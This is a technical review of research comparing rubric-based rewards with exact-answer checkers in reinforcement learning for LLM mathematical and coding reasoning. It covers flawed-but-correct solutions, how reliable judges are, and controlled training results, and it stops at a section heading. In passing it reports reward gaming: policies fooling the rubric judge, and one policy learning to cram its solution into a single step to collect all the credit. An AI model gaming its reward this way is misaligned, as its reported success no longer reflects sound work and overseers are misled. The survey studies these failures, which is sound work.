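The 99% precision of rule-based checkers applies only to the final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how often a right answer comes from a sound solution. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an exact-answer reward and sampled four responses to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the responses and revised the draft into a final list of six types.

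| Failure type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, which happens not to matter | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares it true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused steps, writes the correct x = 1003 without deriving it | 21 |
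| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These failures vary greatly in seriousness, as one of the paper's examples shows. A point undergoes the same process six times: a reflection in the x-axis, a shift up by 2, and a reflection in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. Doing the process twice returns any point to its original position, so the answer is also (−7, −1). The policy trained on exact answers mistook each of the three steps for a full repetition of the process, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. It got the right answer only because both numbers are even. A second policy, trained on rubrics, noticed that two repetitions cancel out and derived the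 answer correctly, but made a mistake in an unnecessary final check. An exact-answer checker gives both solutions a reward of 1, and the paper counts both as flawed, though only the first reaches the answer through incorrect reasoning.

The two policies produced 859 solutions with right answers, and the human annotators judged 304 of them (35%) unsound. The unsound share was 14% on MATH500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench. At least for a policy of this size and by this strict standard, an exact-answer reward is therefore a fair proxy for a sound solution on easier problems but a poor one on olympiad problems.

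Other estimates vary widely, partly because their standards differ. *SEABED* (2026), an audio reasoning benchmark, reports ungrounded or contradictory reasoning in 8.7% to 26.1% of right answers from three models, but another model assigned most of the labels. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50% to 69% for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because the range depends on the paper's own cut-off on a reasoning score. Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of September 2025 on 32 problems that their own policy had solved only by unsound reasoning. Human annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Neither figure is a general error rate, because the problems were chosen to provoke such failures and o4-mini's terse solutions were hard to assess.

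### How a policy reaches an answer that it hasn't derived

Miracle steps suggest that the policy can reach some answers without reasoning. To test this, Mang and colleagues had it give only final answers and collected the 64 most probable. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time, so chance can't explain the result. The 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution.

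The researchers think the model can reach the right answer after its derivation fails partly because it saw the problem and its answer before this training and memorized them. They also considered whether the problems were easy, the answers were guessable, or rough heuristics narrowed the range of answers, and found none of these explanations sufficient. But the evidence for memorization is only a correlation, and they did not test the explanation on problems newer than the model.

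An exact-answer reward gives a recalled answer the same advantage as a derived one, so training reinforces both. But sound methods produce right answers more often than unsound ones, so training should also favour them indirectly. The evidence is divided on which effect prevails. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning before exact-answer training but mostly reasoned rigorously afterwards, as graded by an 8-billion-parameter model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that accuracy can rise without better reasoning. On tasks where the written reasoning hardly affected the final answer and wasn't enough to verify it, policies trained to answer directly improved about as much as those trained to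 reason first.

### A rubric for each problem's reasoning

To address this, Mang and colleagues base the reward on the whole solution. For each training problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a 10-point rubric with criteria that target the six failure types. A criterion might require a solution to state the conditions under which a step is valid, or to link each step to the one before it. The researchers told Gemini not to write criteria that favour one method of solution, and they dropped problems on which its own answer differed from the known one.

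Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to reproduce its scores. They first fine-tuned this scorer on Gemini's analyses and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = 1 − |s_predicted − s_Gemini| / 10

The finished scorer, called a rubric reward model, takes the problem, the rubric and a solution, and returns a whole number from 0 to 10. Neither the rubric-writing prompt nor the scoring prompt includes the known answer.

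The scorer reached an F1 of 0.693 at identifying right answers with unsound reasoning. (F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) A model of similar size that had a list of the six failure types but no rubric for the problem reached about 0.55, and a published model that scores individual steps reached about 0.38. These figures use the cut-off that gave the best result, which counted anything below full marks as unsound. Scores between the extremes were also informative. The share of unsound solutions fell from 98.2% among those that scored 0 to 17.6% among those that scored 10, which is full marks.

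### Changing only the reward

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same 9,000 or so problems for 200 steps, once with the exact-answer reward and once with the rubric reward. They used proximal policy optimization instead of GRPO and kept every other setting the same. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 responses has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% after exact-answer training and 62.6% after rubric training, a difference of about 11 of the 30 problems. If only the answer counts, the paper's results imply 57.9% and 83.9%, so the rubric reward also increased the number of problems the policy could solve at all. This may be because the rubric reward gives partial credit on problems where every answer is wrong, while the exact-answer reward gives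 the policy nothing to learn from.

However, taking the best of 1,024 responses magnifies the effect of the grader's errors. Gemini accepted 9 of the 304 solutions (3%) that humans had judged unsound. If a policy finds the right answer to a problem 100 times, always by unsound reasoning, and Gemini's errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that Gemini accepts at least one of these solutions. A policy that produces more right answers has more chances to get an unsound solution accepted, so part of the gain in verified solutions may come from the gain in right answers.

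The human labels show a smaller change. Each policy gave four responses per problem. Among the responses with right answers, the annotators found 251 sound and 152 unsound solutions after exact-answer training, and 304 sound and 153 unsound ones after rubric training. The unsound share fell from 38% to 33% because there were more sound solutions, though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison may understate the improvement, since the additional problems that the rubric-trained policy solved are probably harder, and hard problems have more unsound solutions.

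The types of error also changed. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer. The counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric. The researchers reason that a rubric reward could not have corrected these. But if the rubric-trained policy produced more of them, excluding them makes its improvement look larger than it was.

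Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the reward model and graded the final reasoning, so a solution could do well at the end just by suiting Gemini's grading. The human check gives some reassurance, because Gemini's F1 against the human labels was 0.90, with sound solutions as the positive class, and it was no more lenient towards the rubric-trained policy. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rubric format from that of the teacher's skill. Gemini might have improved the policy just as much by scoring solutions directly, without rubrics. The researchers didn't test this because they estimated that scoring every step would take about 200 requests per problem. They also trained only Qwen models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and only on mathematics.

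### Telling a rubric's error from a checker's

When a rubric gives a high score to a response that the checker rejected, the first step is to compare the response's final answer with the known answer, using a second checker or a model that sees only those two answers. If they are equivalent, the checker was wrong. If they aren't, the known answer also needs checking, and agreement among models on a different answer is a useful warning sign. *From Small to Large* identifies 94 questions on which all twelve models missed the published answer but at least eight chose the same other answer. The objection to the published answer proved valid for 59 of them. If the known answer is correct, the rubric has given false credit, as the boric acid rubric would give to a well-explained answer that names benzene.

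How to interpret the opposite case, a right answer with a low rubric score, depends on which criteria the response failed. If it lost points only for omissions, like the bare correct sentence about boric acid, the rubric is measuring something other than correctness. If the judge claims there is a mistake, someone has to find the false step and check whether the conclusion depends on it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) did this for 24 right-answer responses that contained a reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an abandoned attempt or the model had corrected it. In seven, the error was in a side claim, and in another seven, the conclusion held despite a calculation slip. Only two had a real gap in the argument supporting the answer.

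How far to trust a judge's objection to a right answer also depends on how common unsound solutions are. On MATH500, Gemini objected to 94 solutions with right answers, but according to the human labels, more than half of them (50) were sound. On the harder OlympiadBench problems, only 18 of its 136 objections, about one in eight, were mistaken. To interpret a disagreement between the judge and the checker, a developer therefore needs a human-labelled sample from the same kind of problem. A second model is a poor substitute. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), one model rejected the reasoning behind 25 right answers among 105 audited solutions to science questions, but pairs of open-weight auditors agreed hardly more often than chance, and there are no human labels to settle which auditors were right.

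Changing the numbers in a problem can sometimes expose a bad method without anyone reading the solution. In the reflection problem, for example, if the point goes through five passes instead of six, the correct starting point becomes (7, 3). The method that treats each sub-step as a full pass now gives (−7, 1), which an ordinary exact-answer checker would reject.

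## Whether rubric scores track correct answers on fixed responses

The simplest way to compare a rubric with a checker is to have a judge use the rubric to grade existing responses whose correctness is known. Since there is no training, the policy can't learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose a policy generates four responses to an easy problem and four to a hard one, and a judge scores all eight with a rubric.

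| Problem | Scores of right responses | Scores of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the rubric accepts every response to the easy problem and rejects every response to the hard one. Six of its eight verdicts are correct, an accuracy of 75%. Accuracy is a poor guide when right and wrong responses are unevenly split, because a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the responses are right. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of right responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected, so accepting everything scores 50%. F1 is 0.75 here, because three of the four accepted responses are right and three of the four right responses are accepted.

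The point-biserial correlation needs no cut-off. It is the ordinary correlation between the score and a variable that is 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, and here it is 0.39. Another option is to pair every right response with every wrong one and count how often the right one scores higher, which happens in 11 of the 16 pairs, or 69%. This share, with ties counted as half, is called the ROC-AUC, and it is 50% for random scores.

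If both responses must come from the same problem, only six pairs remain, and the rubric orders two of them correctly. The other measures look better because the rubric gives higher scores on the easy problem, where most responses are right. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the within-problem figure is the closest to what training uses. On the easy problem, the wrong response would get a positive advantage, and two of the three right responses would get a negative one.

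### A judge tested on 100 responses

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, built rubrics for 16,560 mathematics problems with known answers. They had GPT-5 write several solutions to each problem, sorted these into correct and flawed by comparing them with the known answer, and then had GPT-5 write criteria that captured the difference. "Suggest" criteria describe expected steps, "Pitfall" criteria describe known mistakes, and "Bonus" criteria describe unusually good ideas. Another criterion checks the final answer.

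The researchers tested the judge, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, by having it apply 664 criteria to 100 responses from ten points in a training run.

| Type of criterion | Met in right answers | Met in wrong answers | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest (expected step carried out) | 74.2% | 24.7% | 0.62 |
| Pitfall (known mistake made) | 2.5% | 24.2% | −0.31 |
| Bonus (unusually good idea) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.28 |

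All three correlations are statistically significant, but this means only that they are unlikely to be zero. With 100 responses, a correlation of about 0.2 is significant. If right and wrong responses are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a correlation of 0.2 the wrong response scores higher in 39% of pairs containing one of each. At 0.62, this still happens in 13% of pairs.

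A single Pitfall or Bonus criterion usually gives a right and a wrong response the same score. At the rates in the table, one Bonus criterion scores the right response higher in 12.5% of pairs and ties the rest. One Pitfall criterion scores the right response higher in about 24% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 2%, and ties the rest. The three criterion types together should order more pairs than any one of them.

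The 0.62 correlation probably overstates how well Suggest criteria would order responses to one prompt. It covers the whole sample, so it also reflects differences in difficulty between problems. The sample spans training steps 20 to 200, and the policy carried out more of the suggested steps as training went on. If it also solved more problems over that period, the two trends alone would produce a correlation.

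Some of the agreement also arises because GPT-5 had the known answer when it wrote the criteria. One problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. The three Suggest criteria are to multiply the equations, to expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy) = 12, and to isolate xy + 1/(xy) and state that it equals 10. A response with a wrong answer can't meet the last criterion.

The same rubric could also penalize a right answer. A response that solves for x and y separately and then computes 10 meets at most the last Suggest criterion. A response that multiplies the equations but forgets the 2 meets the first Suggest criterion but gets 12, which is wrong. The two would tie on the Suggest criteria, and only the Pitfall criterion for omitting the 2 and the check on the final answer would separate them. These responses are hypothetical but plausible.

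### Repeatable errors and random ones

Two of the researchers graded the same 664 criteria by hand and agreed with the judge model on 89.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. When the judge model graded ten of the responses ten times each, its verdicts agreed with one another 98.3% of the time. Because it is this consistent, most of its disagreements with people are repeatable, and averaging several of its gradings would not remove them.

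Grading is similarly stable on questions about codebases. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria.

Even at a rate of 0.983, the remaining errors can affect GRPO. If they were independent and evenly spread, a group of eight equally good responses, each graded on 6.6 criteria, would contain at least one spurious score difference 37% of the time. GRPO would then scale that difference up to full-sized advantages. In practice, the errors probably cluster on a few doubtful criteria, which would leave most groups unaffected.

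### Right steps in wrong answers

Rubric scores for right and wrong answers can overlap even if the judge makes no mistakes. Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, had a language model label every step, and could classify 997 of the solutions.

| Final answer | All steps right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 194 solutions | 194 solutions |
| Wrong | 18 solutions | 591 solutions |

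In solutions with right answers, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, while in solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were right. The second figure is generous because the labelling model was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that followed logically from a mistake counted as right.

A rubric that gives credit for steps will thus give some credit to most wrong answers, and it can take points from half of the right ones. Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the reward, as with the unsound solutions that Mang and colleagues found. Criteria that target decisive steps seem to reduce the overlap: wrong answers met only a quarter of the Suggest criteria, although about half of the steps in wrong answers were right. (The two figures come from different samples.)

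### A checklist of known errors

Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built rubrics that list only mistakes. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) reasoning traces that had ended in wrong answers, along with the correct solutions, and asked it what had gone wrong. This produced 234 to 296 error descriptions each for software repair, competition mathematics and chemical engineering.

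To grade a new trace, the same model first summarizes it and picks the relevant keywords from the list. It then checks the trace against the errors filed under those keywords and rejects it if any of them match. For comparison, the model also judged each trace without the list. The counts below are calculated from the rates and sample sizes in the paper, and J is again Youden's index.

| Domain | Judge | Right traces accepted | Wrong traces rejected | Accuracy | J |
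|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No rubric | 32 of 32 | 5 of 41 | 51% | 0.12 |
| Coding | Rubric | 23 of 32 | 26 of 41 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Mathematics | No rubric | 85 of 93 | 5 of 31 | 73% | 0.08 |
| Mathematics | Rubric | 52 of 93 | 19 of 31 | 57% | 0.17 |
| Chemical engineering | No rubric | 32 of 55 | 80 of 103 | 71% | 0.36 |
| Chemical engineering | Rubric | 33 of 55 | 85 of 103 | 75% | 0.43 |

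Balanced accuracy rose by 11.6 points in coding, 4.8 in mathematics and 3.3 in chemical engineering. With so few traces, only the coding gain can be distinguished from chance, and only barely. The coding gain also depends on the model. When Qwen3-235B wrote and applied the rubrics, balanced accuracy in coding fell from 63.4% to 53.6%, although it rose in the other two domains.

In mathematics, the judge caught nearly four times as many wrong solutions with the rubric, but it also rejected 33 additional correct ones. Accuracy fell to 57%, below the 75% it would have scored by accepting every solution. F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, fell from 0.791 to 0.745.

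Rejecting a trace for a single match helps explain the losses. A judge that checks 40 listed errors and wrongly reports each of them 1% of the time will reject about a third of all flawless solutions. Some reported errors may also be real but harmless, like the wrong steps in Xie and colleagues' correct answers. The researchers tried to reduce wrong rejections by making the judge confirm its matches in a second pass, but balanced accuracy fell in all three domains.

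The judge also often failed to recognize errors that were on the list. It rejected only 44% of the wrong traces in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering, even though these traces were from the same sets the error descriptions came from. Those errors had evidently been much easier to find when the correct solution was known.

These values of J are low for a training reward. The rule-based checker cited earlier reached 0.90 on MATH-500, though that comparison is easier. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten and the judge's errors are random, the expected gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 0.35 with the mathematics rubric and 3.33 with a perfect judge.

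### Marks on mathematical proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so expert marks have to serve as the ground truth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the mark by a known number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Language models then graded them using the marking scheme and the reference solution, and the most frequent mark from 16 attempts became the grade.

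The table gives the results for four of the models, and its first row compares the two experts with each other. Weighted kappa works like Cohen's kappa but penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the expert mark, and the bias is the average difference.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Typical error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
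| Human expert | 0.76 | 1.09 | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | +2.15 |

Three of the four models gave too many points. The extra points must have gone to flawed proofs, because a perfect proof already gets the maximum of 7. A constant surplus of two points would not affect GRPO, but this uneven surplus narrows the score gap between flawed and perfect proofs that training depends on.

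The way the models assigned marks caused some of their errors. Ospanov and colleagues had each model write a justification for every mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair the justifications were, with more attempts spent on the promising marks. Kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen, but hardly changed for DeepSeek. Qwen also went from giving too many points on average to giving almost a full point too few.

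Proof marks are a less reliable standard than a known answer. The two experts gave identical marks to only 58% of the solutions, though 85% of their marks were within one point of each other. People seem more confident when judging only whether a proof is correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled proofs as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain, although this doesn't show how often the judges agreed with each other.

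A model grading student proofs erred in the opposite direction. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that two groups of human teaching assistants agreed on 86.7% of rubric grades for solution quality, while the model agreed with the two groups on 67.3% and 62.7%. The model often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took off points for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for an approach that differed from the instructor's.

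Instructions to the judge can address the problem of valid proofs losing points for using a method the rubric doesn't list. The judge prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, ranks mathematical validity above the marking scheme. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge must match its steps to criteria with the same logical role and must not deduct points merely because a listed step is missing.

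### Rubric scores and test results on code

Test suites can check code without relying on an expert's opinion. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used the 500 software repair problems in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository, without access to the hidden tests, and wrote a rubric covering the scope of the changes, the requirements, code integrity and expected behaviour. GPT-5 then scored 16 patches per problem against the rubric without running them.

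For patches by Qwen3-32B, the rubric scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the test results, so a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. As in the example with eight responses, this figure pools problems of different difficulty.

The researchers also used the rubric to choose the best of the 16 patches for each problem, which is a comparison within one prompt. The chosen patch passed the tests on 40.6% of problems, against 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect one. So on the problems where at least one patch passed, the patch chosen with the rubric passed 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a judge without a rubric. For patches by the stronger Qwen3-Coder, that rubric figure was 83%. These results come closest, in this group of studies, to what GRPO needs, but they test only the top score, whereas GRPO uses all 16 scores.

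Rubric quality mattered more than judge quality. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge lowered the share of problems Qwen3-Coder solved from 54.2% to 52.6%, which is within the margin of error. Having Qwen3-32B write the rubrics lowered it to about 43%. GPT-5 also applied Qwen3-32B's criteria less consistently, changing its verdict at least once in five gradings on 9% of them, compared with 2% of Sonnet's.

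Passing patches sometimes scored below 0.7, the researchers' cut-off for acceptance. In a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria in such cases as useful objections, mostly that the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input, and the other 46% as faults of the rubric, such as requiring one particular fix. Some of the low scores were therefore correct, because weak tests let some wrong patches pass. But human developers' patches for the same problems also averaged only 0.82 with Sonnet's rubrics and 0.67 with Qwen3-32B's. Criteria on the scope of changes were often too specific about where an edit should go.

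### Whether false or missed credit dominates

Whether false credit or missed credit is the larger problem varies by subject. Without a rubric, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave far more false credit than missed credit in coding and mathematics, where it accepted 88% and 84% of wrong traces. With the error list, the false credit rate was still higher in coding (37% against 28%), but the missed credit rate was higher in mathematics (44% against 39%) and chemical engineering (40% against 17%).

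Graders err mainly by giving false credit when a flaw is hidden in an otherwise polished response, as in the doctored olympiad proofs, and by denying credit when a correct response differs from what they expect. An extreme case of missed credit comes from *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether coding agents can reproduce research on language models and uses a judge that compares their code with a reference solution. When the judge and human graders disagreed, the judge had nearly always rejected code that the humans accepted.

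A rubric can produce both errors at once. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares an LLM judge using human-refined rubrics with human raters' consensus on 115 patches. In ten cases, the judge overlooked or misapplied a requirement in the rubric. In nine others, the disagreement was over whether to accept changes beyond the original issue, which better error detection would not resolve.

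## Training on rubrics compared with training on exact answers

A rubric can separate right responses from wrong ones fairly well on a fixed set and still train a weaker or stronger policy than an exact-answer checker would. To compare the two, an experiment should train two copies of one base model with the same prompts, algorithm and amount of computation, changing only the reward, and then score both policies by exact answer on new problems. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, and some of the results that people cite for rubric rewards come from rewards that also included an exact-answer check.

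### What has to stay the same

The training algorithm can affect scores more than the reward does. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on exact answers, once with plain GRPO and once with DAPO, the training system that discards unanimous groups. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the policy scored 58.54% with GRPO and 67.26% with DAPO. The reward measured the same thing in both cases, yet the gap of 8.7 points is five times the 1.7 points by which their ordinary rubric reward beat DAPO. A rubric method that adopts DAPO's improvements but is compared with plain GRPO will therefore look much better than it is.

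Training length can also affect the comparison. A policy trained with Xie and colleagues' best rubric method scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after one pass over 16,000 problems (about 125 steps at the paper's batch size) and 61.2% after the full 200 steps. The exact-answer policy scored 52.6% after 200 steps, so comparing it with the shorter rubric run would have reversed the ranking.

For the same number of steps, training on rubrics uses more computation than training on exact answers, because it also requires running a judge model. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), training a Qwen3-8B policy took 2.5 times as many GPU hours with rubrics written in advance as with a rule-based reward, and 3.0 times as many with rubrics written during training. The 2.5 figure excludes the computation used by a 235-billion-parameter model to write rubrics for 36,000 prompts.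 The overhead depends on the set-up. Sanders and colleagues used a small commercial model as the judge and found no significant increase in the time per step.

Two policies trained on the same prompts may not get the same information either. An exact-answer reward shows only whether a response's final answer is right. Xie and colleagues' criteria contain solution steps that GPT-5 worked out, so their reward also passes on part of a stronger model's method. If the policy trained on rubrics performs better, this help may be the reason. A developer who only wants a better policy may not care, but the difference matters when judging whether a rubric approximates a checker.

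### Where known answers enter the comparison

Rubric training can use known answers in two ways. The reward may include an exact-answer check, and the people or models who write the rubric may use known answers or test results to choose criteria. Studies differ on both points, so they test different things.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares an exact-answer reward, a reward for correct intermediate steps, and three mixtures of the two. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent on rubrics that a strong model built from earlier test results. *DynamicRubric* trains a policy with rubrics on open-ended prompts, then tests it on mathematics, science and code. The table classifies these rewards and those used by Mang, Sanders, Xie and their colleagues.

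| Reward | Exact-answer check or test result in the training reward | Known answers or tests used to build the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues, rubric | No | Only to drop problems |
| DynamicRubric | No | No |
| Sanders and colleagues, list of errors | No | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues, coding rubric | No | Yes |
| Palandye and colleagues, steps only | No | Yes |
| Palandye and colleagues, mixtures | Yes | Yes |
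| Xie and colleagues, both rubric rewards | Yes | Yes |

Experiments whose reward is marked "No" in the middle column can show whether a rubric can replace the checker during training, while those marked "Yes" can show only what a rubric adds to the checker. Mang and colleagues' experiment is marked "No", and its rubric-trained policy solved more problems than the exact-answer policy.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, the paper that gave the approach its name, compares rubric rewards with a judge's overall ratings, given with or without a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues didn't train a policy on exact answers, so their results can show that rubrics improve on other judge-based rewards, but not how far either falls short of a checker.

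### Adding a rubric to the exact-answer reward

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode off, using DAPO's settings and changing only the reward. They tested the models on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, all scored by final answer.

| Training reward | Average accuracy, 8B | Average accuracy, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.40% | 54.63% |
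| Exact answer, GRPO | 58.54% | 61.65% |
| Exact answer, DAPO | 67.26% | 72.31% |
| RGR-GRPO | 63.24% | 67.73% |
| Response-level rubric | 68.96% | 73.06% |
| Step-level rubric | 72.53% | 75.81% |

The response-level rubric reward follows *Rubrics as Rewards* in giving every token of a response the same credit. An appendix describes a reward of this kind as a single number that combines the correctness of the answer with the rubric score, but gives no formula. The row for this reward may therefore not be a result for rubrics alone.

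Another experiment in the paper supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept only the Bonus criteria, which reward unusually good ideas, the response-level policy still averaged 68.00%. About a third of the problems have no Bonus criterion, and responses seldom met one in the earlier judge test. A reward based only on these criteria would be zero for most responses, so the policy must have learned mainly from the exact-answer part of the reward.

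The response-level results therefore show that adding a rubric to a checker raised accuracy by 1.70 points at 8B and 0.75 at 32B. These gains are small and uncertain. At 8B, nearly all of the gain comes from AIME 2024 (up 4.9 points) and Minerva Math (up 5.2), while accuracy fell by 2.0 points on AMC 2023. At 32B, accuracy rose on four benchmarks and fell on two.

Xie and colleagues also trained a second exact-answer policy with DAPO, without the instruction to write solutions in numbered steps, which gives a rough measure of how much such results vary. It averaged 67.85%, which cuts the response-level rubric's lead at 8B to 1.1 points. On single benchmarks, the two exact-answer policies differed by up to 3.1 points, with each ahead on some. The choice of judge matters about as much as the rubric. With the step-level reward, replacing GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered the average by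 1.7 points, and using the much smaller Qwen3-4B instead lowered it by 1.5.

Bi and colleagues proposed RGR-GRPO in November 2025 as another way to turn rubric scores into one reward per response. In Xie and colleagues' re-implementation, it beat exact-answer training with GRPO by 4.7 points at 8B and 6.1 at 32B, but lost to exact-answer training with DAPO by 4.0 and 4.6. Whether the rubric method did better than exact-answer training in this comparison therefore depends on the baseline. The result is also weak evidence about how well the original works, because a competing group ran the re-implementation.

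### Credit for single steps

The step-level reward has a larger lead over DAPO, 5.3 points at 8B and 3.5 at 32B. It keeps the exact-answer advantage and adds a separate term for each numbered step of the solution. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion and which step the criterion belongs to. The training code adds up the credit for step k and normalizes it over the responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does with whole responses. A token in step k of response i then receives

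A_i = (outcome reward − group mean) / group standard deviation + (credit for step k − mean credit for step k) / standard deviation of that credit

Take the earlier group of eight responses with two right answers, whose exact-answer advantages are +1.73 for right and −0.58 for wrong. Suppose that half of the eight carry out the expected calculation in step 2 and earn the same credit for it, while the others earn none. The rubric term for step 2 is then +1 or −1. The tokens of that step have these advantages:

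| Final answer | Expected calculation done | Not done |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.73 | +0.73 |
| Wrong | +0.42 | −1.58 |

The rubric reward gives a correct calculation a positive advantage even if the response later goes wrong, whereas the exact-answer reward would make that calculation less likely. This matters because about half of the steps in wrong answers are right.

Xie and colleagues argue that no response can raise its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric, because rubric scores never enter the average that the outcome reward is compared with. The formula doesn't support a claim that strong. If only two of the eight responses earn the credit for step 2, their rubric term is +1.73. A wrong response among them has an advantage of +1.15 on that step, whether it deserved the credit or fooled the judge. Separating the two terms protects the exact-answer advantage from the judge's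 errors, but responses are still rewarded for satisfying the judge. The normalization also compares steps that have the same number, although step 2 of one solution may correspond to step 3 of another.

Most of the gain seems to come from giving credit to individual steps, and little from keeping the correctness and rubric scores separate. When the researchers merged the two scores into one number but still applied it only to the tokens of the scored steps, the 8B policy averaged 72.06%, which is 3.1 points above the response-level policy and only 0.5 below the full method. The normalization was essential. Without it, criteria that every response met still added a positive advantage, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as one step that received all the credit. Its average fell to 56.76%, only 3.7 points above the original model with the same format (53.02%).

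Step-level credit without a rubric did less well. GRPO-VPS, which measures how much each step changes the policy's own probability of the correct answer, averaged 61.68% at 8B, higher than exact-answer training with GRPO but lower than with DAPO. The content of the criteria therefore probably helps. But the benefit could still come from GPT-5's knowledge of the solution, and a comparison with a policy trained directly on GPT-5's solutions would have helped test this.

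The rubric's advantage almost disappears on code. Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12,000 programming problems, replacing the exact-answer check with unit tests. The policies averaged 58.95% across four benchmarks with test rewards alone, 58.35% with the response-level rubric added and 59.31% with the step-level rubric added. The response-level rubric did worse than the tests alone on two benchmarks, so adding a rubric to a working checker doesn't always help.

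It is also unclear whether the rubrics improved reasoning more than exact-answer training did. With one attempt per AIME 2025 problem, 14 of the step-level policy's 30 solutions had the right answer and no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 29 for the response-level policy. The comparison doesn't include the DAPO policy, and a language model judged the steps.

### When a mixture does worse than either part

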